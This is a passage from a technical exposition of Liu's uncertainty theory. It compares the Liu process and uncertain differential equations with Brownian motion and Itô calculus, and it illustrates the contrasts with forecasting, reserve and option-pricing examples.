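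The result depends on the choice of S. Liu and Ma show that S(t) = t(1 − t) selects the linear uncertainty distribution, which has the same formula as the uniform distribution in probability theory. S(t) = sin(πt) selects one steepest at its two ends, and Klein and Mangold construct an S that selects the Gaussian. Someone who prefers the logarithmic S therefore needs a reason. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the logarithm makes the entropies of independent sources add, because it turns products of probabilities into sums. That reason does not apply in Liu's theory, which defines independence with minima instead of products. There, the entropy of a sum of independent uncertain variables is the sum of their entropies under any of these choices of S.

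Klein and Mangold also object that this kind of entropy measures spread rather than lack of information. If a forecaster knows only that a quantity lies between a and b, the entropy is highest when Φ is 0.5 throughout the interval. For a random variable, this means a 50% chance of each endpoint and no chance of anything in between, which is a very specific belief. They compare it to a product whose reviews are half excellent and half terrible. The objection is weaker against Liu than against a probabilist who uses the same entropy, because the Φ of an uncertain variable does not determine the belief degrees of intervals. An uncertain variable with Φ = 0.5 throughout need not favour the endpoints and can describe an unknown number in a known range. Still, Klein and Mangold show that the theorem also holds for ordinary random variables, so if it supports anything, it supports the logistic curve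 and not uncertain measures.

### The operational law

To combine several uncertain variables, Liu uses what he calls the operational law. Let ξ₁, …, ξₙ be independent in Liu's sense, with regular distributions Φ₁, …, Φₙ. Suppose a quantity f(ξ₁, …, ξₙ) strictly increases with the first m variables and strictly decreases with the others. Its α-quantile is then

Ψ⁻¹(α) = f(Φ₁⁻¹(α), …, Φₘ⁻¹(α), Φₘ₊₁⁻¹(1 − α), …, Φₙ⁻¹(1 − α))

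The modeller inserts the α-quantile for each argument in which the function is increasing and the (1 − α)-quantile for each argument in which it is decreasing. This requires no integration over joint outcomes, so calculations are much easier than in probability theory.

The proof for a sum shows why the rule holds. Suppose a manufacturer sells in two regions, and the 90% quantile of demand is 6,000 units in each. If demand is at most 6,000 in both regions, the total is at most 12,000. If the total is at most 12,000, demand is at most 6,000 in at least one region. The belief degree that the total is at most 12,000 must therefore lie between the belief degree that demand is at most 6,000 in both regions and the belief degree that it is in at least one. Under Liu's independence, these are the minimum and maximum of 0.9 and 0.9, so the belief degree for the total is also 0.9. Under probabilistic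 independence, the bounds would be 0.81 and 0.99, and finding the exact value would require the full distributions.

For normal uncertain variables, adding the α-quantiles gives

e₁ + e₂ + (√3 (σ₁ + σ₂) / π) ln(α / (1 − α))

This is the α-quantile of N(e₁ + e₂, σ₁ + σ₂), so standard deviations add. If demand in each of two regions is N(5,000, 1,000), total demand is N(10,000, 2,000). In probability theory, if the regions were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be about 1,400. Because the standard deviations of changes over successive periods also add, the standard deviation of a Liu process grows in proportion to time.

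### Averages are as uncertain as single quantities

Suppose a chain has 100 shops, and an expert describes each shop's weekly sales of a new product as N(100, 20), independent of the others. The operational law implies that every quantile of total sales is 100 times the corresponding quantile for one shop. Dividing by 100 shows that average sales per shop are also N(100, 20). The average keeps the original distribution for any number of independent uncertain variables with the same regular distribution. If the shops' sales were independent random variables with standard deviation 20, the standard deviation of the average would be 20/√100 = 2.

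Uncertainty theory has no counterpart of the central limit theorem that would lead to the normal uncertainty distribution N(e, σ). The average of independent uncertain variables with the same linear distribution also has that distribution, however many variables there are, so a modeller who wants a normal distribution has to choose it at the start.

Liu's answer is sensible if the expert has misjudged the product's appeal everywhere, but it is hard to accept when the errors have separate sources. If 100 different experts each assess an unrelated product, with errors that are all N(0, 1), Liu's rule gives a belief degree of 2.5% that the average error exceeds 2.02, even though the experts as a group would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. A modeller cannot avoid this result by declaring the errors independent, because Liu's theory derives it from that assumption. An insurer who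 followed the rule would conclude that covering many unrelated customers does not reduce relative risk.

### The operational law as extreme dependence

For increasing functions, probability theory can reproduce Liu's arithmetic exactly. The construction draws one random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and sets each quantity to its own U-quantile, so that X₁ = Φ₁⁻¹(U), X₂ = Φ₂⁻¹(U) and so on. The quantities are then high or low together, which is perfect positive dependence. The α-quantile of f(X₁, …, Xₙ) is f(Φ₁⁻¹(α), …, Φₙ⁻¹(α)), as in the operational law.

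A theorem by Yang, included in Liu's textbook, supports this reading from within uncertainty theory. It concerns two functions of one uncertain variable that never move in opposite directions, such as a shop's revenue and sales tax, which both depend on its sales. The proof shows that their quantiles add as those of independent variables do. The distribution of a sum is therefore the same whether its terms are independent in Liu's sense or rise and fall together completely.

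For differences, the rule pairs high values of one variable with low values of the other, so the α-quantile of ξ₁ − ξ₂ is Φ₁⁻¹(α) − Φ₂⁻¹(1 − α). To reproduce this, a probabilist would have to set X₂ to its (1 − U)-quantile, which is perfect negative dependence. Suppose the manufacturer's price per unit is N(50, 5) and the cost per unit is N(40, 5). Liu's rule makes the margin N(10, 10), with a belief degree of 0.14 that it is negative. If price and cost were independent Gaussian quantities, the probability of a loss on each unit would be about 0.08. If they always rose and fell together by the same amount, the margin would be 10 and a loss would be impossible.

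No single joint probability distribution can match the operational law for both sums and differences. For any two random variables X and Y with variance 1, the variances of X + Y and X − Y sum to 4. Under the operational law, the sum and difference of two independent N(0, 1) uncertain variables are both N(0, 2), each with variance 4, for a total of 8. The law in effect uses a different dependence for each calculation, always the one that gives the largest variance.

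However, the forecast with the largest variance is not always the most cautious. The 97.5% quantile of N(0, 1) + N(0, 1) is about 4.04. Suppose instead that two random variables have the same logistic distributions, but within the top 2.5% of each, the highest values of one are paired with the lowest of the other. Their sum is then at least 4.82 with probability 2.5%. A forecaster who knows nothing about how two quantities depend on each other therefore cannot treat Liu's quantile as an upper limit on the risk.

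## The Liu process compared with Brownian motion

A forecast of a changing quantity adds up its changes over successive periods, so the rule for combining independent changes determines how fast the forecast widens. Liu's textbook defines the Liu process, written C(t), by three conditions:

1. It starts at zero, and almost every path is Lipschitz continuous.
2. Its increments are stationary and independent.
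3. The change over any period of length t, C(s + t) − C(s), follows the normal uncertainty distribution N(0, t), so its variance is t².

"Almost all" allows exceptions that together have belief degree 0. Increments are stationary if changes over periods of equal length have the same uncertainty distribution. Independence is meant in Liu's sense, so if several statements each concern a separate period, the belief degree that all of them are true is the smallest of their individual degrees. Wang and colleagues still used the same definition in 2024. The textbook's full name for C(t) is the canonical Liu process, which distinguishes it from the general Liu processes that researchers build from it by integration.

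A path is Lipschitz continuous if there is a limit to how steep it gets. For each path there must be a number K such that

|C(t) − C(s)| ≤ K |t − s| for all times s and t

and K can differ from path to path. The distance a car has covered is a Lipschitz function of time because the car has a top speed. Such a path can have corners, but it cannot jump or become vertical even for an instant.

Setting s = 0 in the third condition shows that C(t) is N(0, t), with standard deviation t. Its α-quantile is (√3 t / π) ln(α / (1 − α)), so each quantile plotted against time is a straight line through the origin.

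| | Brownian motion W(t) | Liu process C(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Paths | Continuous | Lipschitz continuous |
| Joint degree for separate periods | Product | Smallest |
| Change over a period of length t | Gaussian, mean 0 | Normal uncertain, expected value 0 |
| Standard deviation of that change | √t | t |

### Why the spread grows in proportion to time

Liu could not have chosen a variance of t instead of t², because the other conditions rule it out. Xiaowei Chen proved this in *Variation analysis of uncertain stationary independent increment processes* (2012). If an uncertain process X(t) starts at 0 and has stationary independent increments, then X(t) has the same distribution as t × X(1).

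The proof is short when t is a fraction q/p. Divide time into periods of length 1/p, and let g(α) be the α-quantile of the change over one period. Stationarity makes g the same for every period. By the operational law, the quantiles of independent changes add, so the α-quantile of X(q/p) is q × g(α), which is q/p times the α-quantile of X(1), p × g(α).

The textbook's proof covers only rational times, but its result for widths extends to all other times. The gap between two quantiles, such as the 10% and 90% quantiles, adds up over successive periods and is never negative, so it never shrinks as time passes. An additive function of time that never decreases must be a multiple of t. The quantiles themselves are also proportional to t if they change continuously with time.

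This argument does not depend on the logistic curve. Increments that are linear uncertain variables, ranging from −√3 t to √3 t, would also have standard deviation t, though their 97.5% quantile would be 1.65t instead of 2.02t. In probability theory, the variances of independent increments add instead of their quantiles, so the variance is proportional to t and the standard deviation to √t. The two growth rates therefore come from the two definitions of independence. Liu's third condition only fixes the shape of the distribution and the unit of measurement.

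A modeller who wants to use Liu's calculus with a spread that grows like √t has to give up stationary increments. The increments can still be independent, because Liu's condition for independence is that the gap between any two quantiles never narrows, and a spread of √t satisfies it. But if the first year's change has standard deviation 1, the second year's would have to be √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and the third year's about 0.32. The modeller would then have to justify treating each year's change as more predictable than the last.

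### Forecasts at short and long horizons

The table gives the half-width of a central 95% forecast, which is the 97.5% quantile. For the Liu process, the interval has a belief degree between 0.95 and 0.975.

| Time t | Liu process | Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 8.08 | 3.92 |
| 9 | 18.18 | 5.88 |

The widths nearly match at t = 1 only because both processes have standard deviation 1 there. If the unit of time were a month instead of a year, they would nearly match at one month. To use either process, a forecaster has to choose the horizon at which the expert's stated error applies.

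The manufacturer's expert gave an error of 2,000 units for one year. Adding a trend and a scale to the Liu process gives what Liu calls an arithmetic Liu process:

X(t) = et + σC(t)

With e = 10,000 and σ = 2,000, cumulative demand after five years is N(50,000, 10,000). The 95% forecast runs from about 29,800 to 70,200 units, whereas Brownian motion gave 41,200 to 58,800. Ordinary probability gave the same standard deviation of 10,000 for an expert who expects steady sales but does not know their level. A Liu process therefore reproduces the spread for that kind of ignorance, even though its increments are independent by definition.

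For the first month the order reverses. The standard deviation of demand is 2,000/12, or about 170 units, in the Liu model and 2,000/√12, or about 580, in the Brownian one. If the manufacturer used the Liu model to set its stock for the first month, the stock would leave very little room for ordinary fluctuations. Which model is more cautious therefore depends on the horizon, so the Liu process is not simply a more pessimistic Brownian motion.

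The models also differ in how uncertain average demand is over long periods. In the Liu model, average yearly demand X(t)/t is N(10,000, 2,000) over any number of years, so a longer horizon doesn't make the average easier to predict. In the Brownian model, its standard deviation falls to about 890 after five years and 630 after ten. In probability theory, a straight line with a random slope also has an average that is equally uncertain at every horizon, but a probabilist would call its increments completely dependent.

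### Independent increments and the past

In probability theory, the past of a process with independent increments does not help predict its future changes. The definition in *Processes with Independent Increments* (2010) requires the change after time s to be independent of the whole path up to s.

This does not carry over to the Liu process. Once an event B has happened, Liu's rule for conditional belief degrees gives the new degree of A an upper limit of M{A and B} / M{B} and a lower limit of 1 − M{not A and B} / M{B}. The new degree is the value within these limits that is closest to 0.5. Let B be the event that C rises in the first year, which has degree 0.5, and let A be the event that it rises by more than 2.02 in the second, which has degree 0.025. By independence, M{A and B} is 0.025, so the upper limit is 0.025/0.5 and the new degree of A is 0.05. The degree of an equally large fall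 also doubles to 0.05.

Suppose instead that C rises by more than 2.02 in the first year, which had a belief degree of only 0.025. The belief degree that the second year's change is at most x then becomes 0.5 for every x between about −2.41 and 2.41. The forecast has lost nearly all its information, including whether a moderate change is more likely than a large one.

One could defend this as a description of an expert who has just been badly wrong and no longer trusts their own figures. The first year would then affect what the expert should believe about the second, which a forecaster used to probability theory would not expect from increments described as independent.

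### Smooth paths and rough paths

The minimum rule also explains how a process can have independent increments and still have a limit on its steepness. The average slope of C(t) over any period, however short, is N(0, 1). The belief degree that this slope lies between −2.02 and 2.02 is at least 0.95. If someone divides a year into a million periods, the belief degree that all the slopes lie in that range is the smallest of the separate belief degrees, so it is still at least 0.95.

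If each slope independently had a 95% probability of staying within the range, multiplying these probabilities would give a 0.6% chance that all of them do so for a hundred periods and practically zero for a million. In probability theory, a process with continuous paths and stationary independent increments must be Brownian motion with some trend and scale. Its paths are Lipschitz only if the scale is zero, which leaves a fixed straight line. A process can therefore meet Liu's first two conditions and still be uncertain only under a different notion of independence.

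*Some stability theorems of uncertain differential equation* (Yao, Gao and Gao, 2013) gives a theorem on the Lipschitz continuity of C(t) and uses it to find a stability condition for uncertain differential equations. *Continuity and variation analysis of fractional uncertain processes* (Sheng, Yao and Qin) studies a variant meant for irregular movement with long memory and examines whether its paths are Hölder continuous, a weaker requirement than Lipschitz continuity.

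A simple measure of a path's roughness is its total variation, the distance it travels up and down. The sum of the sizes of its changes over short steps from time 0 to t approaches this distance as the steps get shorter. On a Lipschitz path with constant K, each change is at most K times the step's length, so the total variation is at most Kt. For Brownian motion with t = 1 and n equal steps, the expected sum is √(2n/π), which is about 8 for 100 steps and 80 for 10,000. It grows without limit, so a Brownian path has infinite total variation over any period.

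On a Lipschitz path, the sum of the squared changes is at most K²t times the length of the longest step, so it shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. For Brownian motion, each squared change has an expected value equal to the length of its step. The expected sum is therefore t however many steps there are, and with many short steps the actual sum is almost certain to be close to t. This squared variation produces the extra term in Itô's chain rule, and because it is zero for the Liu process, calculus with that process can keep the ordinary chain rule.

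The two processes also treat long runs differently. The belief degree that C rises in every one of the next twelve months is 0.5, the same as for a single month, whereas the probability that W does so is 1 in 4,096. Errors in a Liu forecast therefore have no tendency to cancel.

### Whether a Liu process exists

The three conditions that define a Liu process could contradict one another, so Liu's textbook proves that some process meets them all by constructing one as the limit of simpler processes. For a given n, the construction divides the time from 0 to 1 into n equal steps and takes an independent N(0, 1) variable for each. It sets the value at time k/n to the sum of the first k variables divided by n, then connects these points with straight lines.

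Since standard deviations add, the value at time k/n has standard deviation k/n for every n, as required. If the variables were independent random variables with standard deviation 1, the value at time 1 would have standard deviation 1/√n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. To build Brownian motion this way, one has to divide by √n instead of n.

The textbook's argument has gaps after this point. Liu writes that the approximations "may" be proved to converge in distribution and that one "may verify" that the limit has stationary independent increments, but he does neither. Convergence in distribution concerns the belief degrees at each time, so by itself it does not give paths or joint belief degrees for several increments. Liu also states, without giving a reason, that the limit has a Lipschitz continuous version. The later existence theorem for C(t) only refers back to this result.

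Textbooks supply both steps for Brownian motion. Kolmogorov's construction, which *Diffusion Generative Models* (Yu, 2024) presents for computer scientists, first obtains a process with the right joint distributions at every finite set of times. It then uses bounds on the increments to replace that process with one whose paths are continuous.

The theorem of Yao and colleagues cannot fill the gap in Liu's proof, because it assumes that the process already meets the definition. More recently, He and Liu (2025), in *Sample-continuous stationary independent increment processes in uncertainty theory*, returned to the wider class of processes with continuous paths and stationary independent increments, which includes C(t).

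There is, however, a direct construction that uses only the credibility measures of Liu's earlier work. Let the outcomes be all Lipschitz paths that start at 0, and let K be the steepest slope of a path, up or down. Write Φ for the distribution function of N(0, 1), and give each path the possibility

2(1 − Φ(K))

The flat path has possibility 1, and a path with a steepest slope of 2.02 has possibility 0.05. An event's possibility is the highest possibility of any of its paths, or the value these possibilities approach if no path reaches it. The event's belief degree is its credibility, which is the average of its possibility and its necessity.

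This satisfies the definition:

- **Increments.** To rise by at least y > 0 over a period of length t, a path needs a slope of at least y/t somewhere, and a straight rise needs no more. The possibility of such a rise is therefore 2(1 − Φ(y/t)). Its necessity is 0, because the flat path does not rise, so its belief degree is 1 − Φ(y/t). Falls work the same way, which makes the increment N(0, t).
- **Independence.** If a path has to make given changes over several separate periods, it can go straight across each period and stay flat elsewhere. Its steepest slope is then the largest of the slopes needed, so the joint possibility is the smallest of the separate possibilities. Averaging possibility with necessity preserves this rule.

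A Liu process therefore exists, and the omissions in the textbook do not invalidate the calculus built on it. In this construction, how believable a path is depends only on its steepest slope, so a winding path is exactly as believable as a straight one with the same steepest slope. Liu's central process can thus be built using only a measure from fuzzy theory, which is a little awkward for him because he now argues against fuzzy sets.

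More than one process satisfies the definition, however. The four properties of Brownian motion determine the probability of every event that involves a finite number of times, whereas Liu's conditions do not determine many belief degrees, even for C(t) at a single time. Liu proves only that the expected value of C(t)² is between t²/2 and t². In the construction above it equals t²/2, so the lower bound cannot be improved. Iwamura and Xu found that the variance of C(t)² is between 1.24t⁴ and 4.31t⁴, and Liu lists narrowing these bounds as an open problem. For Brownian motion, the square has an expected value of exactly t and a variance of exactly 2t².

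### Maxima and first hitting times

Many decisions depend on whether a quantity reaches some level before a deadline, not only on where it ends up. Liu's extreme value theorem applies to this question for any uncertain process with continuous paths and independent increments. The belief degree that the process stays at or below x from time 0 to time s equals the smallest value, over all times t in that period, of the belief degree that the process is at or below x at time t.

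For the Liu process and a positive level x, the smallest of these degrees is the one at the deadline, when the distribution is widest. The belief degree that C reaches x by time s is therefore equal to the belief degree that C(s) is at least x:

M{C reaches x by time s} = 1 / (1 + exp(πx / (√3 s)))

The uncertain measure that a Liu process reaches level 1 by time 1 is 0.14. The probability that Brownian motion does so is 0.32, twice its probability of being above 1 at time 1, which is 0.16.

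The factor of 2 in the Brownian case comes from symmetry. Once W has reached 1, it is equally likely to be above or below 1 at the deadline, because its later changes are independent of the earlier ones and symmetric around zero. Paths that reach 1 and end above it have probability 0.16, and so do paths that reach 1 and end below it, so the probability of reaching 1 by the deadline is 0.32.

In the construction from credibility measures, the corresponding belief degrees are both 0.14. The process can turn back after reaching level 1, and a path that rises at a slope just over 1, touches level 1 shortly before the deadline and then dips below it is almost as believable as one that rises straight to 1. But in Liu's calculus, the belief degree that one or the other happens is the larger of the two degrees, not their sum, so it remains 0.14 and the factor of 2 does not appear.

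The theorem also gives the distribution of the first hitting time, which is when the process first reaches a given level. The table shows the results for level 1.

| Deadline | Belief degree, Liu process | Probability, Brownian motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0007 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.495 | 0.92 |

Brownian motion eventually reaches every level with probability 1. For the Liu process, the belief degree that it reaches a given level above its starting point never exceeds 0.5, however distant the deadline. This is reasonable for a quantity with a steady trend in an unknown direction, since a falling trend would never reach the higher level. It poorly describes a quantity that fluctuates, such as the daily temperature's deviation from a seasonal average, which is almost sure to pass a modest threshold eventually.

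The difference matters for financial reserves. Suppose the manufacturer starts with $3 million, expects to earn $1 million a year, and uses a scale σ of $1 million. If the balance follows Brownian motion with this trend, the probability that it ever reaches zero is exp(−6), or about 0.25%, and doubling the reserve reduces this to about 6 in a million. If the balance follows an arithmetic Liu process, the extreme value theorem gives a belief degree of about 0.09 that the money runs out within ten years, and doubling the reserve only lowers it to 0.05.

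As the deadline moves further away, the belief degree approaches 0.14 with either reserve. This is the belief degree that average yearly earnings are negative, and a business that loses money every year will eventually exhaust any reserve. The Liu model is therefore useful as a warning that a reserve cannot make up for a mistaken estimate of the trend. It is nearly useless for deciding how large a reserve should be against ordinary good and bad years, because it does not let those years offset each other.

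Kai Yao extended this approach beyond maxima. *Uncertain contour process and its application in stock model* (2015) introduces contour processes, whose paths one can classify by the process's quantile curves, and shows that taking maxima, integrating over time or applying a monotone function produces another contour process. A 2021 article by Yao, listed in the bibliography dblp, identifies independent increment processes as contour processes. For the Liu process, the α-quantile of the average value over a period is the average of the α-quantiles. The average of C from time 0 to time s is therefore N(0, s/2), whereas the average of W over the same period has standard deviation √(s/3).

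## Integrals and differential equations driven by a Liu process

An arithmetic Liu process has a fixed trend and a fixed scale, but in many forecasts these must vary. An expert may be less sure about the launch year than about later years. A price may fluctuate in proportion to its level, and an interest rate far above its usual level tends to fall. Modelling these cases requires an integral with respect to C(t) and differential equations built on it, similar to those Itô had developed for Brownian motion.

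### The Liu integral

Divide the time from a to b into steps at a = t₁ < t₂ < … < tₖ₊₁ = b. The Liu integral of a process X(t) is the limit

∫ₐᵇ X(t) dC(t) = lim Σ X(tᵢ) (C(tᵢ₊₁) − C(tᵢ))

as the longest step shrinks to zero. Each term multiplies a change in C by the value of X at the start of the step. Liu shows that the limit exists whenever X has continuous paths. Since the paths of C are Lipschitz, this is an ordinary integral on each path, and taking X at the end of each step would give the same answer.

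If the weight is a fixed function f(t), each term of the sum is a normal uncertain variable. Standard deviations add, so

∫₀ˢ f(t) dC(t) is N(0, ∫₀ˢ |f(t)| dt)

Suppose the expert's error has a standard deviation of 2,000 units in the first year and 1,000 in each of the next four. The standard deviation of five-year demand is then 2,000 + 4 × 1,000 = 6,000 units, whereas Brownian motion with the same yearly standard deviations would give about 2,800. The weight 1/(2√t) gives a standard deviation of √s at time s, as in the earlier example of yearly changes that become more predictable.

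Because of the absolute value, positive and negative weights do not cancel. For example, f(t) = 1 − t is positive in the first year and negative in the second. If C were a straight line with an unknown slope, the two years would cancel exactly and the integral from 0 to 2 would be 0. Liu's theorem instead gives the integral the distribution N(0, 1), while Brownian motion gives it a standard deviation of 0.82. So although a Liu process has the same spread at every time as a straight line with an unknown slope, the two are different processes.

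### The chain rule and Itô's extra term

Write ΔC for the change in C over one step. For any division of the time from 0 to s,

C(s)² = Σ (ΔC)² + 2 Σ C(tᵢ) ΔC

The first sum is the squared variation, which shrinks to zero on Lipschitz paths. The second sum approaches twice the Liu integral of C. Therefore

∫₀ˢ C dC = C(s)²/2

which is the ordinary rule for integrating x. For Brownian motion, the sum of squared changes approaches s instead of zero, so

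∫₀ˢ W dW = (W(s)² − s)/2

Taking W at the end of each step would give (W(s)² + s)/2, which is why Itô's definition has to specify the start.

The same thing happens with any smooth function h(t, c). Over a short step, its change is approximately

(∂h/∂t) Δt + (∂h/∂c) ΔC + ½ (∂²h/∂c²) (ΔC)²

For the Liu process, the last term adds up to nothing, which leaves what Liu calls the fundamental theorem of uncertain calculus:

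dh(t, C) = (∂h/∂t) dt + (∂h/∂c) dC

For Brownian motion, the squared increments (ΔW)² add up at the same rate as Δt, so Itô's formula includes the extra term ½ (∂²h/∂w²) dt. In his proof, Liu infers from the expected value and variance of C(t)² that ΔC and Δt shrink at the same rate. This follows more directly from the Lipschitz condition, because |ΔC| is at most a fixed multiple of Δt on each path.

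The two integrals also have different expected values. An Itô integral has expected value 0 under mild conditions, because each change in W is independent of the weight at the start of the step. The Liu integral of C is C(s)²/2, which has an expected value of at least s²/4. A Liu disturbance can therefore shift the expected value of a forecast even though every increment of C has expected value 0.

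### Uncertain differential equations

An uncertain differential equation has the form

dX = f(t, X) dt + g(t, X) dC

The differential equation dX = f(t, X) dt + g(t, X) dC is shorthand for X(s) = X(0) + ∫₀ˢ f(t, X) dt + ∫₀ˢ g(t, X) dC. The function f is the drift and g is the diffusion. On any single path of C, the equation is an ordinary differential equation with the slope of C as an outside input.

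Xiaowei Chen and Liu proved in 2010 that the equation has exactly one solution for a given starting value if some constant L satisfies two conditions for all x, y and t:

- **Linear growth:** |f(t, x)| + |g(t, x)| ≤ L(1 + |x|)
- **Lipschitz:** if x moves to y while t stays fixed, the sizes of the resulting changes in f and g sum to at most L times the distance from x to y

The growth condition stops solutions from reaching infinity in finite time, as the solution of dX = X² dt does at t = 1 if it starts at 1. The Lipschitz condition rules out multiple solutions with the same starting value, such as X = 0 and X = t²/4, which both solve dX = √X dt starting from 0. The proof puts a first guess for X into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. On each path, the differences between successive guesses shrink as fast as the terms of an exponential series. The conditions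 are sufficient but not necessary, and Gao later proved the theorem under local versions of them.

One application is close to the manufacturer's problem. In the Bass model of new products, some people buy on their own initiative and others because earlier buyers influence them. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, describes a 2025 version in which a Liu process drives the number of adopters, and justifies it by the "unbounded variance of the Wiener process". That is no reason to prefer C(t) for modelling the number of adopters, since its variance t² is also unbounded and eventually grows faster. The argument makes more sense for the speed of adoption, because the average slope of W over a step of length h has variance 1/h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, while the average slope of C has variance 1 for every h.

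### α-paths and the Yao–Chen formula

Most uncertain differential equations have no solution that one can write down. Yao and Chen (2013) found a way to calculate the distribution of X(t) without one. For each α between 0 and 1, they replace the disturbance with a constant push and solve the ordinary differential equation

dX^α/dt = f(t, X^α) + |g(t, X^α)| Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile of N(0, 1)

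The solution X^α(t), started at X(0), is the α-path. The Yao–Chen formula is

M{X(t) ≤ X^α(t) at all times} = α

M{X(t) > X^α(t) at all times after the start} = 1 − α

The proof is easiest to follow for α = 0.9, where Φ⁻¹(α) is about 1.21:

1. The slope of C over any period is at most 1.21 with belief degree 0.9. By the minimum rule, the belief degree that it is at most 1.21 in every period is also 0.9.
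2. Where g is positive, C then adds at most 1.21g to the slope of X. Where g is negative, a fall in C raises X, so the proof instead requires the slope of C to be at least −1.21. This also has belief degree 0.9, and C again adds at most 1.21|g|. The two requirements concern separate times, so their joint degree is 0.9.
3. If X and the 90% path meet, they have the same drift and the same |g| at that moment. X cannot be rising faster, so it does not cross to the upper side. The belief degree that X never exceeds the path is therefore at least 0.9.
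4. Reversing the inequalities shows that X stays above the path with belief degree at least 0.1.
5. These two events exclude each other, so their degrees sum to at most 1 and must be exactly 0.9 and 0.1.

Monotonicity and duality imply that X^α(t) is the α-quantile of X(t) at each time. Without the absolute value, a negative g would put the 90% path below the 10% path.

The textbook's version of the proof has some gaps. Step 1 extends the minimum rule to infinitely many periods. The axioms do not guarantee this extension in general, although it holds when C(t) is constructed from credibility measures. Step 3 needs a small margin between the slopes, which Wang and colleagues include in their proof for second-order equations. They also state the formula only for equations with a positive g. Some such restriction is necessary because, if g is 0 everywhere, all the α-paths coincide and X follows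 them exactly, so the belief degree that X stays at or below any of them is 1, not α.

The formula applies to whole paths, whereas quantile curves in probability theory usually apply only to single times. The belief degree that C stays below its 90% curve at all times is 0.9, the same as at any single time. For Brownian motion, the corresponding probability is 0, because W is certain to cross its 90% curve, 1.28√t, at some time.

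### The geometric Liu process

Prices are usually modelled with disturbances in proportion to their level:

dX = eX dt + σX dC

By the ordinary chain rule, d(ln X) = e dt + σ dC, so

X(t) = X(0) exp(et + σC(t))

Liu calls this a geometric Liu process, with log-drift e and log-diffusion σ. Its α-path is X(0) exp((e + σΦ⁻¹(α))t). For a Brownian price to have the same log-drift, the drift in its differential equation must be e + σ²/2, because the extra term in Itô's formula subtracts σ²/2.

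The table shows both processes for a starting price of 100, a log-drift of 0.05 and a log-diffusion of 0.2. Both have the same median, about 105 after one year and 122 after four.

| Years | Liu 10% path | Liu 90% path | Liu expected value | Brownian 10% | Brownian 90% | Brownian expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 134 | 107 | 81 | 136 | 107 |
| 4 | 46 | 322 | 172 | 73 | 204 | 132 |
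| 9 | 18 | 1,388 | 20,459 | 73 | 338 | 188 |
| 10 | 15 | 1,859 | infinite | 73 | 371 | 201 |

After a year, the forecasts are almost the same. By year nine, the Liu process has an expected value of more than 20,000, although the belief degree that the price exceeds 1,388 is only 0.1. The expected value is

E[X(t)] = X(0) exp(et) × σt√3 / sin(σt√3)

as long as t is below π/(σ√3), and it is infinite from then on. Here that happens at about 9.1 years. At that moment the median is 157, and the belief degree that the price is at least x is 1/(1 + x/157). For high prices, doubling x only halves the belief degree, and the total area under this curve, which is the expected value, is infinite. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *The stability of predictor-corrector methods of Runge-Kutta type for uncertain differential equations*, calculate that the expected value of X(t)² becomes infinite in half that time,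 which is about 4.5 years in this example.

This is a serious problem for anything that depends on an average. Liu prices a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a set date, at its expected payoff discounted to the present. In one of his examples, the share costs 20, σ is 0.32, and the option to buy it for 25 in two years is worth 6.91. With the same σ, the expected share price is infinite from about 5.7 years. Any call option with a later date would have an infinite price, though nobody would pay more than 20 for the right to buy a share that costs 20 today. Quantiles remain finite, so a forecaster can still use them at long horizons. There is a separate dispute about whether real prices follow such an equation.

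### A mean-reverting equation

The spread does not have to keep growing. In the equation

dX = (m − aX) dt + σ dC

with a positive a, the drift pulls X towards m/a. Multiplying by exp(at) and integrating gives a normal distribution with

- expected value m/a + exp(−at)(X(0) − m/a)
- standard deviation (σ/a)(1 − exp(−at))

The standard deviation levels off at σ/a. Wei's model of Chinese loan rates is of this type. Replacing C with Brownian motion gives the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose standard deviation levels off at σ/√(2a).

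Suppose the manufacturer's sales start at a rate of 6,000 units a year and tend towards 10,000, with a = 0.5 and σ = 1,000. A forecaster would have to estimate such values.

| Years | Expected sales rate | Standard deviation, Liu | Standard deviation, Brownian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,574 | 787 | 795 |
| 5 | 9,672 | 1,836 | 997 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Good and bad years still do not offset each other in the Liu model, even though the spread of the sales rate levels off. As with C itself, each quantile of an average over time is the average of that quantile over time. Average sales over the first twenty years therefore have a standard deviation of 1,800 units a year, compared with about 410 in the Brownian model.

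The effect of an error in the starting value shrinks over time here. If two solutions start 500 units apart, they are 500 × exp(−at) apart at time t on every path. The equation is therefore stable in Liu's sense, meaning that a small enough error at the start almost certainly stays small forever. The stability theorem of Yao and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because its version of the Lipschitz condition requires a bound that shrinks over time, and the strength of the pull towards m/a is constant. Their condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

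Mean reversion can also prevent the expected price from being infinite. If the logarithm of a price follows this equation and σ/a is below π/√3, the expected price is finite at every horizon.

### What a forecaster gains in computation

To forecast with an uncertain differential equation, one solves an ordinary differential equation for each α, typically 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The simplest procedure is Euler's method, which repeatedly adds the current slope times a short step h:

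X^α(t + h) ≈ X^α(t) + h [f(t, X^α) + |g(t, X^α)| Φ⁻¹(α)]

In the geometric example, twelve monthly steps give a value of 133.5 for the 90% path after a year, compared with the exact value of 133.9. The 99 curves give the quantiles at every time. Their average approximates the expected value, and their maxima and time integrals give the quantiles of the process's maximum and time integral. With Brownian motion, a forecaster without an explicit solution usually has to simulate thousands of random paths or solve a partial differential equation.

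Liu's textbook applies the method to

dX = (t − X) dt + √(1 + X) dC, X(0) = 1

and finds an expected value of about 0.870 at time 1. With Brownian motion the answer is 0.736, the same as with no disturbance at all. In the Liu version, the upper paths have a larger diffusion than the lower ones, so they gain more than the lower ones lose.

A probabilist could, however, simplify the computation in the same way without an uncertain measure, by drawing a single number Z from the logistic distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and solving dX/dt = f(t, X) + |g(t, X)| Z. The quantiles of X(t), of its maximum and of its time integral would all be the same as in Liu's theory. The calculation is easy because one number determines the whole disturbance, which is a strong assumption in either theory.

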